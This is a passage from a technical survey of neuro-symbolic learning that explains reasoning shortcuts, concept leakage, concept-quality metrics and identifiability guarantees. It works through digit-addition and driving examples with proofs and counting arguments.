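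Merging two concepts is worse than swapping them, because renaming can't undo a merge. If the classifier outputs 3 for both 3s and 8s, no renaming can separate them. Bortolotti and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the label only records whether the sum of two digits is odd. An extractor can replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, and every label will still be correct. "Odd" and "even" are human concepts, but the extractor now outputs only two values for ten digits.

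Concepts can merge in a similar way in the driving example. Suppose the "red light" detector activates whenever the frame contains a red light or a pedestrian, and the "pedestrian" detector never activates. Under the rule, the first detector detects a reason to stop, which is a meaningful concept that a person could describe exactly, but it has the wrong name. Renaming it would make the explanations true, but "the car stopped because there was a reason to stop" only restates the decision. Renaming also can't recover the two original concepts, because the detector gives the same output for both.

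The 2026 overview allows for a concept map that is the identity for the combinations of concepts in the training data but not for others. Suppose a red-light detector responds to the pole of the traffic light, and the training footage contains no green lights, so that a pole is visible exactly when a red light is. The detector is always right about red lights on this footage, but it reports a red light when the car reaches a green one.

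A traffic light that has lost power shows neither red nor green, so it has the same true concept values as an empty road. The map has a single entry for both, and that entry will look correct if the training frames include empty roads but no broken lights. Whether the map is the identity therefore depends on which inputs were averaged.

### How complicated a renaming may be

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe matching as a game in which a person tries to transfer the names of their own concepts to learned variables. The person has one knob for each concept and watches the learned variables while turning it. If a variable responds to only one knob, and in a way the person can predict, the person can give it that knob's name. The "red light" detector that also responds to pedestrians fails this test because it responds to two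 knobs.

The second condition, that the person can anticipate the response, is harder to state. Their basic definition requires the learned value, on average, to consistently rise or consistently fall as the human one rises. If digits are treated as points on a number line, this would reject the classifier that swaps 3 and 8, whereas Bortolotti and colleagues accept any reversible change. A looser version of the definition, in the same paper, is meant for concepts that a network encodes in several variables. It requires only that the change be reversible and simple enough for a person to work through in their head. Most people could do this for one swap but would need a lookup table for a random shuffle of all ten digits, even though the shuffle is also reversible. The paper acknowledges that there is no formula for how simple the change must be, and suggests testing this with users.

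The form of the match also affects how many annotated examples are needed to find it. For yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that if each learned variable corresponds to one human concept, the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of concepts. If the relation is reversible but mixes the concepts together, it can take up to $2^\ell$ examples for $\ell$ concepts. For the full driving dataset, that could mean about two million examples instead of a few dozen.

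### Concept leakage

The question of whether a concept's output carries extra information comes mainly from research on *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models, like neuro-symbolic predictors, place a layer of named concepts between the input and the label, but they differ in that they learn the step from concepts to label, usually as a weighted sum, and usually learn the concepts from annotated examples. An explanation lists the concepts and their weights, and a user can correct a wrong concept to see whether the decision changes.

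According to Marconato and colleagues, work by Mahinpei, Margeloiu and others in 2021 showed that annotating concepts does not settle what the learned concepts mean. A model can match the annotations even when information about one concept *leaks* into the score for another.

In an example from Havasi and colleagues (2022), a model has to tell cats from dogs using only two concepts, "tail" and "fur". Cats and dogs usually have both, so this should be impossible. But suppose the network gives "tail" a score of 0.98 for every cat and 0.91 for every dog. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept is correct for every picture. A flexible enough layer on top can put a threshold at 0.95 and classify every animal correctly. The model's explanation for a cat would be that the animal has a tail, which is equally true of the dogs.

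*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* measures leakage using a label that the concepts should not help to predict. The measure compares the best possible predictor that sees the concepts with the best one that sees nothing:

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(y \mid c)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}\,[\log r(y)]$$

$c$ stands for the concept scores, and $q$ and $r$ are the two predictors. If cats and dogs are equally common, the predictor with no input does best by giving each a probability of one half, so its average log-probability is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The scores above allow perfect prediction, which gives an average of 0. The leakage is therefore 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is all the information about the species.

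A result of zero clears the concepts only for the label that was tested. If the "tail" score varied with the colour of the background instead, and the background had nothing to do with the species, the leakage would be zero even though the score carried something extra. (The paper does conclude from zero leakage that the concepts contain no outside information, but the inequality it cites for this step, the data-processing inequality, runs in the other direction.)

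The paper also describes an experiment with white shapes on a black background. The researchers trained an extractor on full annotations of shape and size, using only centred shapes, and then froze it. The new task was to decide whether a shape was nearer the top right or bottom left corner. Shape and size should be useless for this, yet a classifier that received only the extractor's outputs for those two concepts did better than chance. Those outputs changed with the shape's position, which had not varied in training.

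Researchers disagree about the cause. Havasi and colleagues, and Lockhart and colleagues, attribute the problem to representing yes-or-no concepts with continuous scores. Marconato, Passerini and Teso think the underlying problem is that the extractor fails to separate the concept from everything else in the image. Rounding the scores partly tests the two views. It would erase the difference between 0.98 and 0.91, but it would not help if the network missed dogs' tails more often than cats' tails, because the errors would still carry information about the species.

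Handwritten rules leave less room for leakage through scores, since a fixed rule for stopping cannot learn a threshold at 0.95. The Semantic Loss design in which a trained classifier predicts the label from the concepts lacks this protection. Leakage can also occur without soft scores, since the detector that comes on for red lights or pedestrians conveys information about pedestrians even when its output is only yes or no.

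### Scores for concept quality

If annotations are available, the simplest measure is *concept accuracy*, the proportion of concept values that the extractor gets right. It can be flattering when a concept is rare, so researchers also report the F1 score, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

for true positives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose that out of 100 frames, 40 contain only a red light, 20 only a pedestrian, 10 both and 30 neither. The detector that comes on for either has an accuracy of 80% and an F1 score of 0.83 for red lights, which might pass for ordinary noise. The "pedestrian" detector that never comes on still has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 score is zero.

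A *confusion matrix* gives more detail. Each row is a true value, each column is a predicted value, and each cell counts how often that pair occurs. Dividing each row by its total estimates the concept map from the extractor's most probable answers.

The 2026 overview also describes the *collapse score*, which summarises one feature of this matrix, the fraction of possible values that the extractor never outputs. It is $1 - p/m$, where $m$ is the number of possible values and $p$ is the number that the extractor ever outputs. An extractor that uses only four of the ten digits scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. In the driving example, the faulty extractor uses two of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian, so it scores 0.5.

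The table shows these measures for the digit examples if all digits are equally common and the two digits in a pair are independent. F1 is the average over the ten digits, and the last column is the accuracy after the best possible renaming.

| What the extractor does | Accuracy | F1 | Collapse | Accuracy after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps 3 and 8 | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |
| Outputs 3 for both 3 and 8 | 90% | 0.87 | 0.1 | 90% |
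| Exchanges left and right | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |
| Keeps only odd or even, as 1 or 0 | 20% | 0.07 | 0.8 | 20% |

The merger of 3 and 8 has the highest accuracy and the exchange of left and right has the lowest, even though the exchange loses no information and no renaming can undo the merger. The collapse score reverses this ranking. A pure swap of digits scores zero because the classifier still outputs every digit, so a collapse score of zero does not show that the concepts have the right names. It does not rule out a merger either. If a classifier that outputs 3 for both 3s and 8s also outputs 8 for a single badly written 1, it uses all ten values and its score falls from 0.1 to zero.

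None of the four columns shows leakage, because a "tail" score that also reveals the species still rounds to the right answer. The pole detector would also score perfectly unless the test frames included green or broken lights. Every measure here needs concept annotations, which indirect supervision is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whose concepts are the true ones

The concept map is based on the assumption that each input has one correct set of concept values. Marconato and colleagues (2023) assume that a fixed set of hidden concepts produces the label, and that these concepts and stylistic factors, such as handwriting, together produce the image. According to the 2026 overview, people can determine the concepts in MNIST-Addition and BDD-OIA without ambiguity.

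That is reasonable for most handwritten digits, because the writer had a particular digit in mind. It is less convincing for street scenes. If the only people in a frame are on the pavement, one annotator might mark "pedestrian" as true and another as false, each using a sensible definition. A detector that matched the first annotator perfectly would have a concept map other than the identity when measured against the second.

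*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* distinguishes the factors that cause an image from the concepts a person uses to describe it. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and just see that the apple is red. A colour-blind observer may not distinguish wavelengths that affect the image. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for a patient. On this view, a learned concept is interpretable to a particular person and should be compared with that person's vocabulary. Annotations from a general-purpose dataset may use a familiar word in a sense that the person does not share.

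An imperfect match can be enough. According to the paper, people often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and only the concepts used in an explanation need to match. A system that explains whether apples are ripe needs a concept of red that matches ours, but it may not need a matching concept of blue. Even a perfect match does not guarantee understanding, since people can misread an explanation when they are distracted or when it contains too much information.

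In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a concept's name means primarily what whoever wrote the rules intended. If the stopping rule's writer used "pedestrian" to mean "person in the road", the extractor has to learn that meaning for the rule to work as intended. A passenger who reads the explanation, or an engineer who reuses the detector, may take "pedestrian" to mean any person in view.

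## Reasoning shortcuts: correct decisions from wrong concepts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues described it as the general consensus that the rules force the learned concepts to behave as intended. The reasoning behind this view goes roughly like this:

1. The rules fix the role of each concept, meaning how it combines with the others to give a label.
2. Only concepts with the right meanings can fill those roles and yield the correct label on all the data.
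3. Training finds an extractor that yields the correct label on all the data.

Therefore, the learned concepts have the right meanings.

This is a good argument. In chess, a bishop is whatever piece moves the way bishops move, so a bottle cap can stand in for one. If a role is enough to make something a bishop, it might be enough to make a variable mean "4". Digit addition seems to support this, since a classifier that reads every 4 as a 5 will get 4 + 1 wrong. The conclusion is true for a shared classifier trained on every pair of digits, as the next section explains. The third premise is an idealisation, because training can get stuck, but better optimisation might fix that.

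The second premise fails whenever several combinations of concepts give the same label, even if the rules are perfect and the data are clean and unlimited. For example, swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" doesn't change the stopping rule, so their role in the rule can't determine which of them a variable stands for.

### A definition and a short proof

In a toy example from their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues train a digit classifier on two pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A classifier that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 ways to read these four digits that fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

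The obvious remedy is more data, and here it would work. To describe the cases where it doesn't, Marconato and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2023. A *reasoning shortcut* is an extractor that satisfies two conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, D, K) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}, D, K) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \not\equiv p^*(G \mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log-probability of the correct label, so higher is better, and $p^*(G \mid X)$ gives the true concepts. The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. An extractor that misses some pedestrians and therefore outputs "go" gets labels wrong, which further training can correct. Training doesn't correct a shortcut because $\mathcal{L}$ is already at its maximum.

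The 2026 overview restates the definition in terms of concept maps, which removes the pixels. Write $\beta(c)$ for the label that the rules assign to a combination of concepts $c$. For a map $\alpha$ that sends each true combination to a single learned one, the definition becomes

$$\alpha \neq \mathrm{id} \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \;\text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

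where $\mathrm{id}$ is the identity. The concepts may change as long as the label doesn't.

A few lines are enough to prove that shortcuts exist. Suppose two different combinations, $a$ and $b$, give the same label, and some training inputs show $a$. Let $f^*$ be an extractor that gets every concept right, and build another one from it:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } f^*(x) = a \\ f^*(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

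Since $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$, the two extractors lead to the same label on every input. Both therefore fit the labels perfectly, but $f$ is wrong about every input that shows $a$. The concepts are not *identifiable*, meaning that a perfect fit to the labels doesn't guarantee that the extractor has learned them as intended.

In the driving example, $a$ could be "pedestrian, no red light" and $b$ "red light, no pedestrian". The extractor $f$ then outputs "red light, no pedestrian" whenever someone crosses without a red light in view, and the car still stops.

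The proof holds for a training set of any size, because the two systems agree on every possible input. The rules are correct and no label is noisy. The network only has to be flexible enough to compute $f$, so restricting it is one way to exclude shortcuts. The next section covers this and other ways.

By this proof, training an unrestricted network can rule out reasoning shortcuts only if each label in the training data comes from exactly one combination of concepts. But then anyone who knew the rules could work out the concepts from the label, so the labels would amount to concept annotations and the supervision would no longer be indirect.

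Machine learning researchers already used the word "shortcut" for cases such as an image classifier relying on a watermark or background that happens to appear with the object in the training data, instead of on the object itself. Marconato and colleagues note that reasoning shortcuts can also come from skewed data, but can occur without it. The driving shortcut remains even when the dataset contains every combination of lights and pedestrians.

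### Counting the maps that fit

How much room do the labels leave? The 2023 paper answers this with a counting theorem for *deterministic* maps, which send each true combination to one learned combination with certainty. The theorem has two assumptions: every input has definite true concepts, and every combination of concepts leads to exactly one label. The number of maps that fit is then

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for all } g \in S\big\}$$

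where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the maps that the extractor can express, $S$ contains the combinations that occur in the training data, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each map that meets the condition and 0 for the rest. The identity always fits, so the number of deterministic shortcuts is $N - 1$.

If the extractor can express every map and the training data cover every combination, the sum turns into a product:

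$$N = \prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}$$

with $n_y$ for the number of combinations that give the label $y$. Each of these $n_y$ combinations can go to any of the $n_y$ without changing the label, and each choice is independent of the others.

Take the driving rule with only the two concepts it uses. "Stop" has three combinations (a red light, a pedestrian, or both) and "go" has one, the empty road. The count is $3^3 \times 1^1 = 27$, of which 26 are unintended. That is not nothing, since there are 256 maps altogether and the labels eliminate 229 of them. Every map that survives gets the empty road right. The maps differ in what they do to the three combinations that mean "stop":

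| Effect on the three "stop" combinations | Number of maps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The intended concepts |
| Rearranges them | 5 | "Red light" and "pedestrian" trade places |
| Reduces them to two | 18 | A pedestrian alone becomes a red light alone |
| Reduces them to one | 3 | Every reason to stop becomes a red light alone |

Of the 26 shortcuts, 21 lose information that no renaming can recover. The other five keep the information, but only the one that swaps the two names meets Bortolotti and colleagues' condition for a match up to renaming. Another of the five reports red lights correctly but turns on "pedestrian" when the frame contains a red light or a pedestrian, but not both. A person could learn to decode this, though few people would want to read it in an explanation.

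The number of maps that fit grows quickly. Adding the green light, which the rule ignores, gives six combinations for "stop" and two for "go", so $6^6 \times 2^2 = 186{,}624$ maps fit. If one network processes both images in digit addition, the count is about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$. For the full driving dataset, Marconato and colleagues found that 280 combinations of the relevant concepts lead to "stop", seven to "move forward" and one to neither. The count for "stop" and "move forward" alone is $280^{280} \times 7^7$, which has 692 digits.

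These counts don't measure how likely a network is to learn a shortcut, because training doesn't pick a map at random. A task with a single shortcut could be worse than one with millions if training favours that one. A defender of the original argument could say that networks will tend towards the natural concepts, because red lights look like each other and not like pedestrians. That may be true in some tasks, but the meaning would then come from the network's learning biases and the look of the images rather than from the rules. Networks could also tend towards shortcuts, since one detector for anything that makes a car stop might be easier to learn than two separate detectors. Only experiments can show which tendency is stronger.

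A second example shows how much the extractor's structure matters. Suppose each input is a picture of two bits, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The label 0 comes from 00 and 11, and the label 1 comes from 01 and 10, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ maps fit the labels, and 15 of them are unintended. One of the 15 sends both 00 and 11 to 00, and both 01 and 10 to 01.

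If a shared extractor reads the two bits separately, it has only four options: read a bit correctly, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. A constant output makes the two bits look the same, so the reasoner answers 0 even for 01. Correct reading fits the labels, and so does flipping, because two bits differ after flipping exactly when they differed before. Sharing therefore cuts the 15 shortcuts to one, the bit flip, which more data cannot remove.

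With three bits, the label is 1 when the number of ones is odd. An unrestricted extractor has $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ maps that fit the labels. But a shared extractor that flips every bit gets every label wrong, because flipping three bits changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so a shared extractor has no shortcut left. The concept "bit" is the same in both tasks, but the rules of this one lack the symmetry that made flipping every bit a shortcut in the other.

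### When the network does the reasoning itself

In the most extreme case, the network predicts the label itself and uses the concepts only to encode it. For digit addition, someone could assign one pair of digits to each of the 19 possible sums, say (0, 0) to (0, 9) for the sums up to 9 and (1, 9) to (9, 9) for the rest. An ordinary classifier that predicts sums directly from pixels could then output the assigned pair instead of the sum. Given images of a 4 and a 5, it would predict the sum 9 and output the digits 0 and 9, which the reasoner would add to get 9.

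This construction works with any rules, provided that at least one combination of concepts leads to each label. It can turn any conventional classifier into a neuro-symbolic predictor whose every decision follows from its concepts by the rules. The formal guarantee of compliance holds, but the reasoner only converts the concepts back into the label that the classifier had already chosen. In the digit example, the extractor uses 19 of the 100 possible pairs, so its collapse score is 0.81.

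The three maps in the last row of the driving rule table are of this kind. Each turns "stop" into a fixed combination of concepts and "go" into an empty road.

Training may avoid this in arithmetic, because the network would have to learn addition from examples, which looks harder than learning ten digits and leaving the sums to the reasoner. This argument is weaker for driving, where the network only has to learn whether there is some reason to stop. On the full driving dataset, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog assigned the same combination of concepts to all frames with certain labels. A shared digit extractor can't do this, because it processes one image at a time and has no access to the sum.

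### Why changing the training method does not help

Switching to another training method does not help when the shortcut is deterministic. Suppose the images show a 0 and a 2, the label is their sum, 2, and the extractor predicts two 1s with complete certainty. Since 1 + 1 matches the label, DeepProbLog's loss, the Semantic Loss penalty and the shortfall in Logic Tensor Networks are all zero, and Abductive Learning has nothing to repair.

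Every method that follows ordinary logic when its predictions are certain accepts the same deterministic maps, so the count $N$ depends on the rules, the data and the extractor but not on the method. The choice of method can still affect which of these maps training reaches.

### Mixtures of shortcuts

An extractor's concept predictions can be uncertain and still lead to the correct decision. Suppose that for every frame with a red light and no pedestrian, the extractor assigns probability 1 to "red light" and 0.3 to "pedestrian". The probability of "stop" is still 1, because a red light means "stop" with or without a pedestrian. This extractor is a weighted mixture of the intended map (0.7) and a map that adds a pedestrian who isn't there (0.3).

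For probabilistic logic, the general argument takes one line. If two maps both give the correct label $y$ with certainty, then a mixture with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ does too:

$$P(y) = \lambda \cdot 1 + (1-\lambda) \cdot 1 = 1$$

The intended map always fits, so a single deterministic shortcut is enough to create infinitely many mixed ones.

In DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, independent concept predictions rule out some mixtures, as they did for the digits 0 and 2 earlier. With an even split between "red light alone" and "pedestrian alone", an empty road gets a probability of one quarter, and the probability of "stop" falls to 0.75. Logic Tensor Networks arrive at the same number by another route. Marconato and colleagues show that with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the usual fuzzy "or" gives

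$$\lambda + (1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda) = 1 - \lambda + \lambda^2$$

which is 0.75 for an even split and always below 1 unless one of the weights is zero.

However, a concept map is an average over many inputs, so a network can also mix shortcuts across frames. It might classify pedestrians correctly by day and as red lights at night, which would make its concept map a mixture. Neither of the limits just described would prevent this, because on each frame the concept predictions would be certain and the label would be right.

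### When removing the deterministic shortcuts is enough

Mixtures are numerous, but with probabilistic logic an engineer only has to worry about deterministic maps, which a computer can count. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no mixed ones either. This is because a label can have a probability of 1 only if every combination with positive probability leads to that label. Suppose an extractor fits the labels perfectly but gives some weight to a wrong combination. Choosing one learned combination with positive weight for each true combination, and including the wrong one among them, gives a deterministic map that fits the labels but isn't the identity. That map is a deterministic shortcut.

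Bortolotti and colleagues extended the result to other reasoners with a condition called *extremality*. In the form that Marconato and colleagues give in 2026, it applies to any two combinations $c$ and $c'$ whose most probable labels differ, and to any weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1:

$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\; \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big)$$

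Here $\beta$ takes a probability distribution over combinations and returns a probability for each label. The condition requires the reasoner to be less confident when the extractor spreads probability over concepts that lead to different labels. For instance, if an extractor gives the digits (0, 1) probability 0.3 and (0, 2) probability 0.7, the sum 2 gets probability 0.7. If it gave either pair probability 1, that pair's sum would also get probability 1. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss meet the condition, and so do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

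A reasoner that looks only at the most probable combination would violate it. If the extractor gave the correct digits a probability of 0.6 and some wrong digits 0.4, this reasoner would return the correct sum with full confidence, and a loss based on that answer would never remove the remaining 0.4. (Abductive Learning answers this way at test time, but its training loss does penalise the doubt.)

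The result also assumes that each combination of concepts has exactly one label. Suppose a red traffic light means stop, green means go, and amber allows either, and the drivers in the data stop at half of the amber lights. An extractor that reports each amber light as red or green with equal probability predicts their behaviour as well as the correct extractor does, even though always reporting amber as red, or always as green, would not fit the data. Marconato and colleagues prove that mixtures like this, made of maps that don't fit individually, can occur when the rules allow more than one label, and counting only the deterministic shortcuts would miss them.

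### Rules that a network satisfies by default

A network can trivially satisfy a rule of the form "if P then Q" on every input by never asserting P, because the rule is false only when P is true and Q is false. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, distinguish this failure from confusing one concept with another.

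Their example is a digit classifier that receives annotated examples of every digit except 6. In place of the missing annotations, it gets the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 after a half turn. A person could learn what a 6 looks like from this rule. The network may instead learn never to output 9 for a rotated image. The rule's condition is then never met, so the network satisfies the rule without learning anything about 6s. It must still recognise the ordinary 9s in its training data, so it would have to tell them apart from upside-down 6s, but handwriting may well contain enough small differences for that.

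The gradient can favour this solution. If the network gives the premise a probability $p$ and the conclusion a probability $q$, and treats them as independent, the implication holds with probability

$$1 - p(1-q)$$

This changes at a rate of $-(1-q)$ with respect to the premise and $p$ with respect to the conclusion. A network that has never seen an annotated 6 will probably start with a low $q$. With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, the rates are −0.9 and 0.3, so lowering the probability of the 9 improves the score three times as fast as raising the probability of the 6. As $p$ falls towards zero, so does the training signal for recognising 6s.

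In a reasoning shortcut such as swapping red lights and pedestrians, by contrast, the network does output the concepts as true, and the reasoner needs them to reach the label. Takemura and Inoue illustrate this with MNIST-Half, a small addition task whose training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the classifier chooses among the digits 0 to 4, three ways of reading the digits fit these sums. One of the two wrong ways reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which still gives 5 and 6 for the last two sums.

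Whether a driving system can satisfy its rule without detecting anything depends on how the engineer writes the rule. Suppose the rule states only that a red light or a pedestrian implies stopping, so the car may also stop for other reasons. An extractor that predicts an empty road in every frame never breaks this rule. The Semantic Loss does not penalize it, and the separate label head can still learn from the images when to stop. DeepProbLog does penalize it, because in its standard form an empty road makes "stop" and "go" equally probable, so half of the probability goes to the wrong label. If the rule is instead "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian", a "stop" label requires at least one of the two concepts. The extractor can then no longer predict an empty road in every frame without breaking the rule, but it can still learn any of the 26 shortcuts.

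## When labels on the decision are enough

The driving rule leaves 26 shortcuts open, but digit addition can leave none. Suppose a shared extractor reads each image separately, and write $h(a)$ for the digit it outputs when the image shows an $a$. If the training data contain every pair of digits and the extractor fits all the sums, then $h(a) + h(b) = a + b$ for every $a$ and $b$. Some of those pairs show the same digit twice, which gives

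$$h(a) + h(a) = 2a$$

and so $h(a) = a$. A classifier that reads 4 as 5 gets a pair of 4s wrong, and no error on another digit can make up for it. The identity is the only map that fits.

The rule of addition doesn't achieve this alone. If one network takes in both images and outputs a pair of digits, it can replace any pair with another that has the same sum. One pair adds up to 0, two add up to 1, and so on up to ten for the sum 9 and back down to one for 18. The counting theorem of Marconato and colleagues then gives the number of fitting maps mentioned in the previous section:

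$$1^1 \cdot 2^2 \cdots 9^9 \cdot 10^{10} \cdot 9^9 \cdots 2^2 \cdot 1^1 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{78}$$

An intermediate case uses one classifier for the left image and another for the right. To fit all the sums, the left classifier must shift every digit by the same amount $t$ and the right one by $-t$. But the left classifier must output a digit from 0 to 9 for both a 0 and a 9, so $t$ must be zero.

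| Extractor | Maps it can express | Maps that fit every sum |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, applied to each image | $10^{10}$ | 1 |
| A separate classifier for each position | $10^{20}$ | 1 |
| One network that processes both images | $10^{200}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ |

The rules and the data are the same in all three rows. The shortcuts disappear when the prediction for one digit can't depend on the other image.

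### Which pairs the training data must contain

The proof used only the ten pairs of equal digits, but other selections also work. In the toy dataset with just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 maps fit. Marconato and colleagues add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves only one of the 60 maps. The pair 5 + 5 fixes $h(5) = 5$. Then 4 + 5 fixes $h(4) = 4$, 5 + 3 fixes $h(3) = 3$, and finally 3 + 2 fixes $h(2) = 2$.

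The same reasoning works for any set of pairs. Let $d(a) = h(a) - a$ be the classifier's error on the digit $a$. If $a$ and $b$ appear together in a training pair, their errors must cancel, so $d(b) = -d(a)$. Let the ten digits be points, with a line joining any two that appear together. The error changes sign with each step along a line. If a digit has a route back to itself with an odd number of steps, its error equals its own negative and must be zero, and so must the error of every digit connected to it. A double is such a route, with one step, and the pairs 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 3 + 1 make another, with three.

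The limits of the digit range can also fix a value. If the training data pair 5 with each of the other nine digits and contain nothing else, the other nine digits must all shift by the same amount, and again 0 and 9 leave no room for a shift. So the right nine of the 55 possible pairings are enough, but a million photographs of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 leave the same 60 maps as one photograph of each.

### Labels that are nearly right

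These arguments assume a perfect fit to the labels. Real classifiers make some errors, and they see a finite number of examples. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, prove a guarantee that allows for both. In their basic setting, each training example contains $k$ items, such as $k$ images of digits, and one shared classifier labels them all. Their condition on the rules, which the 2026 overview calls *k-unambiguity*, concerns only examples whose items all have the same value:

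$$\beta(a, a, \dots, a) \neq \beta(b, b, \dots, b) \quad \text{whenever } a \neq b$$

As before, $\beta$ gives the label for a combination of concepts. Addition meets the condition, since $k$ copies of a digit $a$ add up to $ka$, which is different for each digit. So does multiplication, since $a^k$ is also different for each digit. The XOR of two bits fails it, because 00 and 11 both give 0.

The condition is necessary because Wang and colleagues want a guarantee that holds however common or rare each value is, even in the worst case, where every image shows the same value. If every bit is 0, every XOR label is 0, and a classifier that reads every bit as 1 still predicts every label correctly.

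The condition is also sufficient, for a reason that fits in a few lines. Suppose the classifier reads $a$ as $b$ in a fraction $p_{ab}$ of all images. If the $k$ items in an example are independent draws, all of them will be $a$s misread as $b$s in a fraction $p_{ab}^k$ of examples, and k-unambiguity makes the label wrong each time. Adding up over all possible misreadings gives a lower limit on the label error $R_Y$ in terms of the concept error $R_C$. With $v$ possible values for each concept,

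$$R_Y \;\ge\; \sum_{a \neq b} p_{ab}^{\,k} \;\ge\; \frac{R_C^{\,k}}{\big(v(v-1)\big)^{k-1}}$$

Turned round, this says that the concept error is at most a constant times the $k$-th root of the label error.

A root is a weak guarantee when $k$ is large, and on some tasks the concept error is as large as the guarantee allows. Suppose the task is to predict the product of two digits, and 99% of the images are 0s and the rest are 1s. A classifier that reads every 1 as a 2 has a concept error of 1%. It gets the product wrong only when both images are 1s, which happens in one example out of 10,000, so the concept error is exactly the square root of the label error.

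Addition does much better because changing a single digit always changes the sum. For two digits, the label is wrong whenever the classifier misreads exactly one of them, so

$$R_Y \ge 2R_C(1 - R_C)$$

If 1% of the sums are wrong, this means the classifier misreads either at most about 0.5% of the images or at least 99.5% of them. The root bound is almost useless by itself, since it allows a concept error of up to 95%, but it rules out the second case. The concept error is therefore at most about 0.5%.

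XOR, for example, is not k-unambiguous. The same inequality applies, and high label accuracy still implies that the classifier gets either nearly all bits right or nearly all of them wrong, but nothing rules out the second case.

### How many examples it takes

From the root bound, Wang and colleagues derive a number of training examples that is enough for a concept error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

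$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{v^{2k-2}}{\varepsilon^k}\left(d\,\log(6vkd)\,\log\frac{v^{2k-2}}{\varepsilon^k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

$C$ is a constant and $d$ is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. The result assumes that some classifier in the class gets every label right and that training finds one with no errors on the training labels.

With ten digits and a target of 5% concept error, the fraction in front grows from 40,000 for two images per example to $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ for four. For rules like addition, where changing one item always changes the label, Wang and colleagues replace the fraction with $1/\varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This is 20 in both cases. Their experiments fit the second formula. When the system was given the rule, a weighted sum of digits, the classifier was more than 98% accurate on single digits,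 even with ten digits in each sum.

How the items are sampled matters as much as their number. Wang and colleagues assume that each example consists of $k$ independent draws from one distribution. Digit addition satisfies this if researchers pair the images at random. The toy dataset doesn't, because a 4 always comes with a 5, so it has 59 shortcuts even though addition is k-unambiguous. Drawing the digits 2 to 5 independently would produce doubles, whose sums would fix every value.

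Dropping the shared classifier weakens the guarantee as well. Wang and colleagues consider two independent classifiers on data in which the left image always shows a 1 and the right image always shows a 7. The left classifier can output 7 and the right one 1, and every sum is still correct. The table above showed that this is impossible when the data contain all pairs, but the guarantee also has to cover data that don't. Wang and colleagues therefore also assume that no classifier under consideration has an error rate above some fixed value below 100%, and they note that a small annotated set could establish this.

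They also extend the condition to concepts of different kinds. Suppose one classifier reads two digits from 1 to 9, another reads an operator, + or ×, and the label is the result. The condition fails because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so the operator can't be learned from data in which every digit is 2. It holds if the digits run from 3 to 9.

A rule can fail k-unambiguity and still identify every concept on a particular dataset. For example, the label might record only whether the first digit is greater than the second. Two equal digits always give "no", so the rule is as ambiguous as possible by Wang and colleagues' definition. But if the data contain every pair, a shared classifier that fits the labels must preserve the order of the ten digits. The only order-preserving way to map the ten digits to themselves is to leave each unchanged, so one yes-or-no label per pair is enough to determine all ten.

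### How much a label rules out

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, look at the rules from another direction and ask how many combinations of concepts a typical label excludes. They call this number the *knowledge complexity*:

$$KC = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\,\big|\{c : (c, y) \not\models K\}\big|\,\Big]$$

The name "knowledge complexity" is a little misleading, since a high value means the labels are informative. For the stopping rule with two concepts, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one. If the two labels are equally common, the knowledge complexity is 2. The maximum is one less than the number of combinations, which is 3 here. The rules reach it only if every label in the data comes from exactly one combination.

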